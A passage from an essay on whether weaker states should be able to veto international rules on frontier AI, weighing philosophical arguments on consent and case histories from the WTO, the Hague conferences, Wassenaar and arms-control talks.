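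Besson answers that a democratic state's refusal to consent is an exception to international law's authority in a particular case, though consent is not what makes that law valid or gives it authority. International law is not democratic, but democratic states are accountable to their people, so requiring these states' consent is a way to give their people an equal voice. She describes consent as an agreement to keep disagreeing. For example, a state can join a treaty with reservations, which exclude or change the effect of certain terms for that state. It can also persistently object to a new customary rule.

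In both examples, the objector is exempt and the rule still applies to everyone else. This is what we would expect if refusal is an exception to the rule. A veto would block the rule for everyone. So Besson's account gives democratic states a strong case for staying out of a rule, but no case for stopping other democracies that have consented to it.

Weaker states can still use Besson's conditions on consent against the AI powers. She requires that states consent freely, fairly and with adequate information. A country that signs a treaty because it would otherwise lose its supply of chips has not consented very freely. Its complaint is about the threat, and the obvious remedy is to remove the clause that cuts off outsiders.

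### When a refusal is unreasonable

Even the right to stay out has limits if states have duties to each other. The American philosopher Thomas Christiano defends a system based largely on state consent, but argues that states must cooperate on morally mandatory aims, such as keeping the peace and avoiding environmental catastrophe. A state may reject a particular treaty if it has a reasonable objection, for instance that the treaty wouldn't work or would divide the burdens unfairly, but it may not refuse to help while benefiting from everyone else's efforts.

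Preventing an AI catastrophe is plausibly an aim of this kind. The fortieth state could reasonably object that the compute cap protects today's leading developers and does nothing for safety, and the others should answer that objection. But if it objects because it wants the business of developers who are trying to escape the cap, its objection is not reasonable, and on Christiano's view the others have grounds to press it to join.

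It is hard to say who should decide whether a refusal is reasonable. The United States and China could easily call every inconvenient refusal unreasonable, and weaker states would have good cause for suspicion. Requiring states to explain their refusals publicly would be safer than letting the AI powers overrule refusals they found unconvincing, but this would be difficult to enforce against a government that doesn't mind giving bad reasons.

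The duties Christiano describes weigh more heavily against a veto than against staying out. If a state needs a decent reason to withhold its own help, it needs a much better one to stop others from helping.

### How few people could block a rule

Giving every state an equal vote gives people very unequal influence, though supporters often speak of states as if they were persons, each with an equal claim to respect. The UN estimates the world's population at about 8.3 billion and that of Tuvalu, its least populous member, at roughly 9,500. If every state had a veto, a government representing about one person in 870,000 could block a rule for everybody.

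The figures below assume that all 193 UN members vote, and that the states with the smallest populations are the ones that object.

| Rule for adopting a decision | Objectors needed to block it | People they would represent | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity or consensus | 1 | About 9,500 | 0.0001% |
| Two-thirds majority | 65 | About 78 million | About 1% |
| Simple majority | 97 | About 280 million | About 3% |

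These are extreme cases. Small states don't all vote the same way, and Tuvalu would take a risk by blocking a treaty that almost every other government wanted. Still, the table shows how much the decision rule matters. Under a two-thirds rule, the governments blocking a treaty would have to represent about 8,000 times as many people as a single state with a veto might.

Equal voting has a similar problem, since the 129 smallest members could form a two-thirds majority with less than a tenth of the world's population. But voting purely by population would be worse for small countries. India alone has roughly twice as many people as those 129 states together, and Tuvalu would have almost no influence. Supporters of sovereign equality can fairly say that Tuvaluans are a people with a country of their own, and that voting by population would give this no weight.

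This is a good reason to give small states more weight than their populations alone would justify. It is harder to justify a veto this way, since one Tuvaluan's share of the blocking power would be about 150,000 times one Indian's. Besson wants consent to give the people of democratic states an equal voice, but that ratio is hard to call equal unless one counts peoples rather than individuals.

Population does not raise this problem for the right to stay out of a treaty. When Tuvalu declines to join one, its roughly 9,500 people refuse the obligations only for themselves. Other people may be harmed if Tuvalu then hosts something dangerous, but they can still make their own rules.

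### Would the strong bargain?

The last step in the argument is that a veto gives weaker states bargaining power. Delegates can speak for hours without changing a word of a treaty, but strong states have a reason to listen more carefully to a state that can block it. How much they will concede depends on what they would lose if that state used its veto.

Suppose a treaty that combines limits on frontier AI with a fund for poorer countries is worth 10 points to the United States, which could get 9 from a separate deal with China instead. The treaty is worth 8 to Barbados, which gets only 1 if there is no treaty. The numbers are invented, but they reflect the fact that the United States has other ways to pursue its aims and Barbados mostly doesn't.

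The same formal veto is far more useful to the United States than to Barbados. If Barbados vetoes the treaty, the United States loses a tenth of its benefit. It will concede something to avoid that, but not much, since it can leave the talks and negotiate with China directly. If the United States vetoes the treaty, Barbados loses seven eighths of its benefit, so it might accept a much smaller fund or weaker safety rules to keep the United States in.

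Giving every state a veto is a poor way to make up for unequal power. A veto is worth more in a negotiation to a state that can more easily do without an agreement, and the AI powers can do so most easily. Only a veto reserved for weaker states would avoid this problem, and the AI powers have little reason to accept one.

Weaker states could strengthen their bargaining position by acting together. If a hundred of them threatened to stay out and host whatever the treaty banned, the American deal with China might be worth 4 instead of 9, because developers would have many other places to go. The United States would have a strong reason to offer a larger fund. The hundred states could do this without a veto if they kept their promises to each other, which may be difficult once the United States starts offering chips to the first few that sign.

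A single country can also bargain by threatening to stay out of a treaty if the other parties need it to join. Malaysia has data centres that a compute treaty would have to cover, so its absence would leave a gap. Tuvalu has nothing comparable. If the AI powers want a UN body to approve their treaty but don't care whether Tuvalu joins, Tuvalu's right to stay out gives it no leverage, but a veto over the approval would give it a lot.

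The premise about bargaining therefore supports a veto most clearly for states whose participation nobody needs. These states often have the fewest other means of protection. They also tend to be the smallest, so the population objection is strongest in their case.

### What the argument supports

Reasonable disagreement and Besson's account of consent support a state's right to stay out of the rules without being threatened with the loss of its chip supply. Non-domination supports a fair vote, with extra protection for states that would otherwise always lose. It also counts against letting one government control the safety of all the others. The claim that AI powers will favour themselves supports a fair vote too in most cases, since weaker states can vote together against a rule that hurts them as a group.

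The case for a veto is strongest when a rule would do lasting damage to a particular state, most other states have accepted something in return for allowing it, and the harmed state has nothing else to bargain with. A veto over the harmful term alone would be enough to protect that state. The state could block a clause that closed its data centres, but not a ban on AI-designed biological weapons.

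## Have vetoes protected weaker states in practice?

Weaker states have sometimes benefited from refusing terms that stronger states wanted. One early success was at The Hague in 1907, when 44 governments met to write rules on war and the peaceful settlement of disputes.

### A world court with reserved seats

The United States, Germany and Britain proposed a permanent world court. Each of the eight great powers would always have a judge on it, while the other states took turns. Ruy Barbosa, who led Brazil's delegation, objected that this ranked sovereign states by their strength. He wanted every state to appoint a judge. Most of Latin America and several small European countries also rejected the ranking.

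The states that objected to the world court had something close to a veto. The Hague conferences, as Viola and colleagues note, gave each state one vote or worked by unanimity or consensus. In practice near-unanimity was enough, so Brazil could not block anything alone. Another proposed court, for ships captured in war, also favoured the great powers. Brazil cast the only vote against it, and the conference adopted the treaty anyway. The world court failed because many states objected. The conference only recommended that governments set it up once they agreed on how to choose the judges.

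In 1910 the United States, Britain, France and Germany tried to bypass the objecting states by drafting an agreement to start the court among themselves, but it never took effect. A world court needs most states to take part, so the four powers had no good substitute for the other states' agreement.

When the Permanent Court of International Justice opened in 1922, no state had a reserved seat. The members of the League of Nations elected the judges, and Barbosa was among the first, though he died without hearing a case. His side had waited fifteen years, but the delay probably did little harm, since governments would not have had to bring their disputes to the earlier court.

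### Cancún

Developing countries had a much clearer veto at the World Trade Organization's (WTO) meeting in Cancún in September 2003. The European Union and Japan wanted negotiations on four new subjects: foreign investment, competition law, government purchasing and customs procedures. Many developing countries feared new obligations they could not afford to carry out or that would limit how they regulated foreign companies.

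Two years before the Cancún meeting, India had insisted that negotiations on the four subjects could begin only by "explicit consensus". The chair of the earlier meeting confirmed that any member could therefore hold them up until it was ready to agree. African countries and their allies used this power at Cancún. The EU offered to drop two of the subjects, investment and competition, but the African side would not accept any of the four, South Korea wanted all of them, and the chair ended the meeting.

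Developing countries' refusal led the WTO to drop three of the subjects from the round in 2004. It also got them better terms on the fourth, customs procedures, where the resulting agreement lets them set their own timetables and delay some duties until they get help.

It also had drawbacks. Benin, Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali had come to Cancún to ask rich countries, above all the United States, to end subsidies to their cotton farmers, and went home without a decision. The American trade representative, Robert Zoellick, said he would not wait for the "won't-do" countries and would make deals with willing ones. The following year the United States signed a trade agreement with five Central American countries and the Dominican Republic that had a full chapter on investment. The veto at the WTO did not protect small countries from the same demand for investment rules in smaller negotiations.

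Some people who followed the talks would object to calling Cancún a triumph of formal rules. In *The High Stakes of WTO Reform*, Gathii reviews a book by Fatoumata Jawara and Aileen Kwa, who describe WTO negotiations as a game between "unequally matched teams" with few rules and no referee. In their account, a few rich countries dominate the agenda, and secretive methods helped cause the deadlock. Formal rules may still have protected weaker states at Cancún, because a country that had little part in writing a text may have no way to influence it except to refuse the whole thing.

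### Indonesia's virus samples

Indonesia won concessions without a veto. By early 2007, the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more people there than in any other country. Governments routinely sent samples of such viruses to laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO), which passed them on to vaccine makers. Indonesia stopped sending samples after its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian sample. In a pandemic, rich countries would buy most of the supply, and Indonesians might get none.

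In 2011, after four years of negotiations, WHO members adopted a framework under which governments should share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, and companies that use the shared material have to give something back. A vaccine maker can, for example, promise to donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it is produced. Manufacturers also pay half the running costs of the laboratory network, then about $28 million a year.

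Indonesia could speak and vote in WHO's assembly, like any other member, but it could not block a decision there. Its leverage came from its control over the virus samples, which the assembly could not have obtained just by outvoting it, even by a huge majority. Indonesia's sovereignty also mattered, because it gave the government authority over what left its territory, but this is a right to stay out rather than a veto.

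Withholding virus samples was dangerous. If H5N1 had begun to spread easily between people during those years, vaccine makers might have lost weeks, and Indonesians would have been among the first to suffer. The tactic may also work less well next time, because laboratories can now build a vaccine strain from a published genetic sequence instead of a physical sample.

### Steinberg's study of consensus

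In most trade negotiations, weaker states have done worse than they did at Cancún. Consensus let every member block a decision at the WTO and under its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg 2002) examines how this rule worked and why the results so often favoured the United States and the European Community, now the European Union.

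He argues that governments bargain in two ways. When they bargain by the rules, each knows that the others can refuse, so a deal has to leave nobody worse off, and the gains are roughly equal. When they bargain by power, they also use advantages outside the rules, such as the size of their markets. Every state still has the same formal veto, but some can make it very damaging for others to use theirs. The members can then reach a consensus that leaves some of them worse off.

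Steinberg found that rounds of trade talks opened with bargaining based on states' legal equality and closed with bargaining based on their power. This order favours powerful states because the binding obligations are agreed at the end. In between, the Americans and Europeans dominated the agenda by deciding which proposals became the text that other states had to respond to.

Steinberg argues that powerful states keep a rule that gives everyone a veto partly because it gives them information. A government that objects has to explain what it objects to, and whoever is drafting the package can then work out how little will satisfy it. He calls the system "organized hypocrisy" because it honours sovereign equality in form while power determines the results. Viola and colleagues similarly argue that because cooperation has to last, strong states reassure weak ones with formal guarantees and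 take most of the gains in return.

Consensus may not have been adopted to protect weaker states. GATT members originally decided by majority vote. In *Uruguay Round Negotiations*, Beder, a critic of corporate influence on governments, writes that members moved to consensus from 1959, after many developing countries had joined, so that no bloc of developing countries could take control.

### How the Uruguay Round closed

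The Uruguay Round, the talks that created the WTO, ran from 1986 to 1994. The United States wanted new rules on services, foreign investment and intellectual property, including patents on medicines. India, Brazil and other developing countries resisted, and many thought they could sign some agreements and ignore others, as states had been able to do in the previous round. Raghavan (1990), in *U.S., EEC Pressure Tactics to Force Third World Conform*, reported that some diplomats from developing countries privately planned to do this. They took little part in the negotiations on subjects they disliked because they didn't expect to sign the results.

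American officials came up with a way to stop them, which some of them called "the power play". Beder quotes Steinberg's account of how they built support for it in Washington in the spring of 1990 and won over the European Community that October. The plan went roughly like this:

1. Put every agreement into one package, so that a country could join the new trade organisation only by accepting all of it.
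2. Have the United States and the Community join the new organisation and leave the old GATT.
3. Since their GATT promises would then lapse, leave any country outside the new organisation with no guaranteed access to the two largest markets in the world.

The Europeans were more cautious about the timing. In a paper that Raghavan quotes, they argued that leaving GATT immediately would distract from the talks, but that the idea could be "used as a leverage" if too few countries accepted the results.

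Suppose, for illustration, that GATT is worth 10 points to a developing country and the new package is worth 7. If the country could veto the package and keep GATT as it was, it would refuse and keep its 10. But if refusing means that the Americans and Europeans leave GATT, it gets only 2, so it accepts the 7. It has joined the consensus without being overruled, but it is 3 points worse off than before.

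A veto can preserve an existing arrangement only if the other side can't take that arrangement away. The right to stay out failed to protect weaker states for the same reason. A country could still decline to join the WTO, but doing so meant losing the trade arrangement it already had.

Besides the threats over trade in the new organisation, individual countries faced pressure. According to Beder, the United States imposed trade sanctions during the round on countries that would not change their patent laws, and made aid to Brazil conditional on patent reform. The drafting procedure also made the unpopular agreements hard to remove, even though the consensus rule is supposed to protect states from text they dislike. From 1991 the negotiators worked from a single text that already contained those agreements, and anyone who wanted to change it needed a consensus. An American official later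 said this meant that "only us and possibly the EU could do it".

Uruguay Round negotiators adopted the main texts, some 550 pages, by consensus on 15 December 1993 (Simmonds, 1994, *Closing the Uruguay Round*). SUNS (1993), a news service covering trade talks from Geneva, reported bitterness among developing countries after the Americans and Europeans kept everyone waiting until the last 48 hours while they settled matters between themselves.

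In a thesis on the bargaining, the trade law scholar Lamp doubts the more favorable account, in which developing countries accepted the patent rules in exchange for better access to rich countries' markets for farm goods and textiles. Brazil and India had never agreed that the subjects could be traded against each other. The limits on textiles departed from GATT's own rules, so poorer countries thought they were entitled to have them removed anyway. The United States and the European Community had also worked out the farm agreement largely between themselves. Lamp quotes the trade lawyer Robert Hudec, who said at the time that rich countries were proposing to compensate developing countries "simply by agreeing not to destroy the market access" they already had.

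I think most readers of the record would agree with Lamp about how the round closed, but weaker states did get something. According to SUNS, many of them believed that the WTO's new dispute settlement system would give them some security against unilateral pressure. Brazil later used it to win a case against American cotton subsidies, a better result than West African growers got from the Cancún meeting.

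### Why weaker states still defend consensus

Weaker states want to keep consensus, which would be strange if it served them so badly. In July 2026, a small group of powerful members pressed for changes to how the WTO makes decisions. Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia, reports that a large majority of developing countries refused, calling consensus a treaty right they had already secured through concessions in the Uruguay Round.

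Weaker states have reasons to keep the consensus rule. The threat that closed the Uruguay Round required two huge markets to act together with a replacement treaty ready to sign, which rarely happens. Without such a threat, a veto blocks new obligations quite well, as it did at Cancún. If consensus were abandoned, weighted voting might replace it, which would be worse for these states.

But procedure can still weaken the veto. *MC14 in Yaoundé*, an analysis for the South Centre (Naidu, 2026), reports that during preparations for the WTO's ministerial meeting in Cameroon, the chair of the General Council would consider a proposal for the ministers' declaration only if members had already secured consensus on it. Officials also went outside the WTO's formal bodies to hold consultations on reforming the organization. A small delegation thus needs everyone's agreement just to have a new idea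 considered for the text, much as in 1991. Even objecting takes resources, because the WTO's founding agreement counts only objections from members present at the meeting, and some of the poorest members have no permanent office in Geneva.

Developing countries also use the veto against each other. More than 120 WTO members, most of them developing, have agreed on rules to make foreign investment easier. Van den Bossche's *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* describes how India has refused to let them add this agreement to the WTO's rulebook. India wants the organisation to deal with older promises to developing countries before it takes up new subjects. That is a serious argument, but many of the countries that support the agreement are poorer than India.

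### Krisch on going around consent

The veto at Cancún kept competition law out of the WTO, but American and European competition law still affected developing countries. Krisch (2014), in *The Decay of Consent*, treats this as part of a wider pattern. He studied competition law, climate change and the financing of terrorism to see whether governments facing shared problems were abandoning the requirement of consent. He found that international law had mostly kept this requirement, but that powerful states were governing more through informal bodies and their own national laws.

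Antitrust is the clearest example. Governments failed to agree on global competition rules in the 1920s, and in 1945 an American court held that US law applied to foreign companies' conduct if they intended to affect imports into the United States and did so. Two later attempts at a global agreement failed because the United States did not support them, and the European Community eventually took an approach similar to the American court's. Other governments complained that this approach exceeded the limits of jurisdiction, but companies complied because they needed access to both markets. By 2003 the United States had little reason to want a WTO agreement, which might have weakened its rules. Krisch notes that the United States and the developing countries both rejected the proposal.

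Both sides got what they asked for at Cancún, but with very different results. Developing countries avoided a treaty, but the only enforcement that worked remained with powerful states. American authorities went on pursuing cartels that raised prices for Americans. A cartel that hurt only buyers in Kenya, for example, was mostly left for Kenya to deal with, since the US Supreme Court confirmed in 2004 that American law did not reach harm of that kind abroad. Krisch thinks developing countries probably benefit least from this arrangement.

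On climate, he found that governments had shifted much of the work from the universal treaty talks to smaller groups, whose decisions were usually non-binding. On terrorism financing, the Security Council bypassed treaty-making with Resolution 1373 in 2001. The Financial Action Task Force, a body of mostly rich states, also writes standards for banks everywhere, though most countries had no vote on them. It can publicly list countries that fall short, which makes foreign banks wary of dealing with them.

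The three fields don't prove that this happens everywhere, because Krisch chose them expecting to find change there. In each, governments needed to cooperate and influential ones knew it, but they disagreed about what to do. Frontier AI fits that description well, so his findings are a better guide to AI than to a field such as postal rates.

He also separates problems by whose help is needed to solve them. Some need effort only from the biggest contributors, so a group of large states can deal with them alone. In others, everyone's security depends on the least careful country. Problems of the second kind should give a weak state leverage, because the others can't succeed without it. But when the problem was terrorism financing, strong states responded with orders from the Security Council and the threat of listing. A country whose cooperation is indispensable may therefore face threats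 instead of getting a better offer.

### Whom the shift serves

Krisch thinks most states lose from this, since the informal alternatives tend to be more hierarchical. Eyal Benvenisti, a lawyer, and George Downs, a political scientist, doubt that there was much to lose. Their *Comment on Nico Krisch, "The Decay of Consent"* argues that consent never did much to restrain the most powerful states, which could choose among many treaties and forums and present the result as freely agreed. Borrowing a comparison from the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, they say most states consent to treaties the way people click "I Agree" on Microsoft's terms, because "one cannot afford to be out, and one cannot afford to leave."

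They suspect that open domination may protect weaker states better than the pretence of consent did. When a powerful government stops claiming that everyone agreed, people start asking it for reasons, and it may have to offer consultation or some right to object. They think Krisch has not shown that most states have less influence in these newer procedures than they had in the old treaty talks.

The American chip rules offer some evidence for both sides. Washington dropped its country tiers after partners complained, but it invited comments on the November 2026 rule only once the rule was in force. Foreign governments can explain their objections at length, with no assurance that anyone will act on them. That seems closer to "thin procedural compensations", a phrase Benvenisti and Downs quote from Krisch, than to real accountability. Benvenisti and Downs's point about consent is harder to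 dismiss, since the close of the Uruguay Round fits it almost exactly.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate export controls on conventional weapons and dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses), decides by consensus. A veto there has been testing Krisch's argument since 2022. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, it replaced a Cold War group of seventeen states, and its founders wanted to remove obstacles to Russia's access to high technology. Russia became a member. Shivam Kumar prefers the Arrangement to the American chip tiers.

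Members of the Wassenaar export control regime keep common lists of goods that each agrees to control under its own laws. Adding an item requires consensus, and since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used its veto to block many additions, including ones for new technologies. Late in 2024, WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) reported that the United States and its allies were considering a "Wassenaar minus one", which would exclude Russia.

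Wassenaar members have not needed to expel anybody, because the lists set a minimum and any member can control more without the others' permission. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands all restricted exports of chipmaking machines without going through the arrangement, and in 2024 the United States began to waive some licences for countries that adopted matching controls. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that in 2025 a growing number of states, along with the EU, adopted controls on items that Russia had kept off the Wassenaar lists.

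The Wassenaar Arrangement still operates. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records that members updated the lists again in December 2025, and SIPRI describes such changes as incremental. In September 2026 the European Commission added chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips to the EU's list. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the update combined decisions taken by consensus with extra commitments that EU members had made within Wassenaar. Some efforts to work around the veto therefore take place within the arrangement itself.

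Russia is not a weak state, but its veto protected it very little. Russia used the veto to keep items off a shared list, but its main suppliers stopped selling it those items anyway.

The deadlock at Wassenaar has reduced, but not eliminated, the influence of weaker members such as Argentina, Mexico and South Africa over the common lists. Each can insist on changes when controls pass by consensus, but a smaller group can adopt controls outside Wassenaar without their agreement. They retained some influence because members had discussed many of the items before Russia blocked them. The five countries singled out for licences under the November chip rule, including Malaysia, had no such influence because none of them belongs to Wassenaar.

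Russia was not to blame for everything that happened outside Wassenaar. Members agreed at the start not to direct the arrangement against any particular state, so it was never a likely place to adopt American controls aimed at China. The United States would probably have acted on its own anyway.

When every member of an agreement has a veto, a large member can also use it to keep a small state out, as Russia has done to Montenegro, a country of about 620,000 people. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025) cites a Montenegrin government document according to which the country meets every condition for membership, but Russia has been obstructing new members.

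### When a veto protects

A veto protects weaker states when stronger states need the body's approval and have no good alternative. Barbosa's side had this leverage in 1907 because a world court without most of the world's states would hardly have been worth creating. The objectors at Cancún had it while the EU wanted investment rules that covered the whole WTO, but lost it wherever a bilateral deal would do. In the Uruguay Round, weaker states lost this leverage because stronger states created an alternative for themselves.

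A weaker state's leverage over AI rules depends largely on whether stronger states need its cooperation. Dario Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would need laws and enforcement almost everywhere, since a laboratory in any country could break it. Barbados could withhold its cooperation without having a veto, as Indonesia did when it withheld its samples. But the governments that control the chip supply could enforce much of a cap on training compute without asking Barbados.

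A veto gives small states more bargaining power when the AI powers want something that only a wider body can provide. Suppose they want UN inspectors to visit data centres in countries that would never admit American or Chinese officials. A small state that could block the UN's approval might get a promise of chips or a vote on the limits in return for its consent. How much it got would depend on how badly the inspections would go without that approval.

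The objector must also be able to bear the consequences of refusing. Brazil lost almost nothing when the court failed in 1907, but Malaysia's data centres already depend on American licences, which Washington could tighten the week after a Malaysian veto.

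## What does it cost when one state can block a safety measure?

When one government can block an AI rule, every other country may have to live without it. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman argues in *Against Consent* (2012) that international lawyers overvalue the protection consent offers and almost ignore this drawback. He thinks requiring consent creates a strong bias towards the status quo, which does the most harm on the largest shared problems, such as climate change and nuclear weapons.

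### Why worthwhile agreements fail

Guzman's simplest example is a state whose factories pollute its neighbour. In invented numbers, stricter controls would cost the polluter 5 and save the neighbour 8, leaving the two together 3 better off. The polluter still refuses, because it would bear the whole cost and get none of the savings. Economists call this change a Kaldor-Hicks improvement, meaning that the winners gain more than the losers lose. A consent rule allows only Pareto improvements, in which nobody loses.

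The neighbour can get the polluter to agree by paying it 6, which leaves the polluter ahead by 1 and the neighbour ahead by 2. Guzman accepts that such payments can in theory get every state to sign any worthwhile agreement. But somebody has to work out who loses, how much, and who should pay them, and that gets harder with every additional state. Twenty-three states negotiated the original GATT after the Second World War. By the time Guzman wrote, the WTO had 153 members, and its latest round of talks had gone on since 2001 without success.

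He acknowledges that states may be more willing to follow rules they have accepted, and that every government's approval of a rule is about the best evidence anyone could have that it does more good than harm. But compliance achieves little if the rules require little. He points out that international law would have a perfect compliance record if it only required people to breathe in oxygen and breathe out carbon dioxide. He also doesn't think legitimacy requires unanimity, since most people would call a national parliament undemocratic if one member could stop any law.

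Guzman's argument is weaker against the right to stay out of an agreement than against a veto. He writes that because any state can object, only changes that benefit every affected state can go ahead. That is true of the polluter and its neighbour, since neither has anyone else to deal with. Among 193 states, one refusal stops the other 192 only if the body decides by consensus or if a single outsider can undo what the others achieve.

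He also concedes that consent does not protect a state from agreements among others, a point that supporters of the veto could use. The members of the oil cartel OPEC have all consented to its practices, which leave most other states worse off. An oil importer with a veto over OPEC would be much better protected than one that is merely free not to join, and a weaker state might want a veto over AI rules for the same reason.

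Guzman's modest remedy is for international organisations to issue more recommendations without waiting for every member to agree, and for governments to press reluctant states to follow them. He has some sympathy for global democracy but considers it utopian, partly because states would have to consent to it. The UN's AI panel, which exists despite American opposition, already gives advice without every member's agreement. Such advice might improve how countries report AI incidents, but it probably won't stop a company from training a model it expects to earn billions.

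### The odds of 193 approvals

The chance of unanimity falls quickly as the number of states grows. If each of the UN's 193 members independently approves a safety measure with probability 0.99, the chance that all of them approve is 0.99^193, or about 14%, so a measure that every government is almost certain to accept would fail about six times out of seven.

| Chance that each state approves | Chance that all 40 approve | Chance that all 193 approve |
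|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13% | 0.005% |
| 99% | 67% | 14% |
| 99.9% | 96% | 82% |

If any one of 193 states can block a measure, it has an even chance of passing only if each government refuses about one proposal in 280. Under a two-thirds rule, even the measure in the top row would pass practically every time, because about ten states would refuse on average and it takes 65 to block.

But governments don't really decide independently. They consult each other and often vote in blocs, and a lone objector comes under pressure to give way. If the 193 states behaved like ten blocs, each with a 99% chance of approving, the measure would have about a 90% chance of passing. Negotiators also rewrite a text until the objections stop. Consensus bodies therefore adopt far more measures than you would expect from the table, but often by weakening them, a drawback the table doesn't show.

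Holding out also becomes more tempting as agreement gets closer, because a state that knows all the others have agreed can demand more for its own approval. A 99% chance of approval is very generous for the United States, given its stance on global AI rules. If its chance were 20% and every other state's were 99%, the measure would have about a 3% chance of passing under unanimity.

### Choosing a rule before knowing the decisions

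In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked which voting rule people would choose before they knew what decisions lay ahead. Each member of a group faces the cost of being outvoted, which falls as a decision requires more votes and disappears under unanimity. But members also spend time and effort reaching agreement, and this cost rises steeply near unanimity, when each of them can hold out. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs, and for many decisions that rule requires less than unanimity.

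One harm of letting a single state block a safety measure is that states may never adopt one. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, Malaysia is choosing a voting rule for a new AI treaty body. Under majority rule, there is a 20% chance that the body adopts a bad rule, which would do Malaysia 10 units of harm, and a 10% chance that it adopts no safety rule, which would do 8 units. The expected harm is 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 8, or 2.8 units. Under unanimity, Malaysia can veto the bad rule, but the chance of no safety rule rises to 60%, so the expected harm is 0.6 × 8, or 4.8 units. With these numbers, Malaysia should choose majority rule, even though it will sometimes be outvoted.

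Unanimity is better for Malaysia only if the bad rule would cost it more than 20. A rule that permanently closed its data-centre industry might cost that much. The same rule would give Barbados little reason to want a veto, because it has much less to lose from limits on data centres. The case for a veto is stronger for a state that expects to lose votes often. If the bad rule still costs 10 but is more than 40% likely, unanimity is also better.

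The answer also depends on how dangerous AI is. With the original probabilities and a bad rule that does a harm of 10, requiring unanimity is better if the harm from going without a safety rule is less than 4. So even if two governments agree completely about sovereignty, one that thinks people exaggerate the risks of AI can consistently want a veto, while one that fears a catastrophe can oppose it.

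### Pakistan and the material for nuclear weapons

The Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states in Geneva, decides by consensus. In 1995 its members agreed on a mandate to negotiate a ban on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons, but the negotiations have never got far. Larger powers caused much of the early delay. China wanted parallel talks on weapons in space, and the George W. Bush administration decided that nobody could effectively verify a ban. In 2009 the conference adopted a work programme that included the treaty. Pakistan joined that consensus, then blocked the steps needed to carry out the programme, and it has continued to oppose negotiations on those terms.

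Pakistan argues that India has a larger stock of fissile material and that a ban on new production would lock in the gap. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to let India buy uranium for civilian reactors, which left more of its own uranium for weapons. The United States, Russia, Britain and France had already stopped producing fissile material for weapons after building huge stocks. Latecomers could make the same complaint about a compute cap that let existing data centres keep running.

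The complaint is reasonable, but the deadlock has allowed India and Pakistan to keep producing material for weapons. SIPRI's estimates suggest that each has about twice as many warheads as in 2010, if not more. Other governments could have negotiated a treaty elsewhere, but it would not have bound Pakistan, and India would have had little reason to join without Pakistan.

### India and the test ban

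In August 1996, India blocked a nuclear test ban in the same conference. It wanted the nuclear powers to commit to a timetable for disarmament, and it objected to a clause that kept the treaty from taking effect unless India ratified it. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it the following month by 158 votes to 3, so India's veto delayed adoption by only a few weeks.

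The clause India disliked did much more damage than India's veto, which the General Assembly got around by putting the treaty to a vote. The clause lists 44 states with nuclear power or research reactors, and any of them can keep the treaty from entering into force by not ratifying it. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Thirty years after the vote, the treaty is still not in force.

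The treaty has still done some good. Its monitoring stations are running, and between 1999 and 2025 only North Korea is known to have carried out a nuclear explosion. But until the treaty enters into force, inspectors cannot use it to visit a suspected test site.

### Bolivia and the climate package

At the 2010 UN climate conference in Cancún, Bolivia alone opposed the final package. It thought the promised emissions cuts were too weak to prevent disastrous warming. The parties had never agreed on a voting rule, so they worked by consensus. Mexico's foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, who was presiding, said that consensus did not mean unanimity and declared the package adopted over Bolivia's objection.

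Bolivia had a decent legal argument, since a formal objection normally prevents consensus. But almost every other government wanted the package, which included a new climate fund, and nobody was willing to lose it to defend the procedure. Two years later, the chair of the climate conference in Doha overruled Russia in the same way. In 2013 Russia, with Belarus and Ukraine, stopped one of the negotiating bodies from starting work throughout a two-week session. A chair can overrule a lone objector, but that state may then obstruct the next meeting.

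### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

In November 2013, governments agreed to hold talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. A group of government experts has met every year since 2017. Chesterman calls progress "halting, at best", with long disputes over definitions, and observes that states better able to deploy such weapons tended to be less willing to accept even non-binding commitments.

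In September 2026, nearly 130 countries at the talks agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The day before, Le Poidevin (2026) reported doubts that they would agree on anything, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that on 23 October Peru's ambassador proposed that states start negotiating a treaty, with a draft ready by 2028. Six days later, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

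The Convention's 128 parties met in Geneva in November to decide. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a campaign group's count of 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. The Convention works by consensus, so these objections prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The parties instead told the experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and put off deciding whether it would be binding.

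The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that Israel also opposed binding rules. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and negotiators spent hours on the last night arguing over a few words. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse".

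Some observers want willing states to restart negotiations outside the Convention. Supporters of a landmine ban did this in the 1990s and adopted a treaty in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might pressure the major arms producers, but it would not bind them.

### Who did the blocking

The table counts the five permanent members of the Security Council as great powers.

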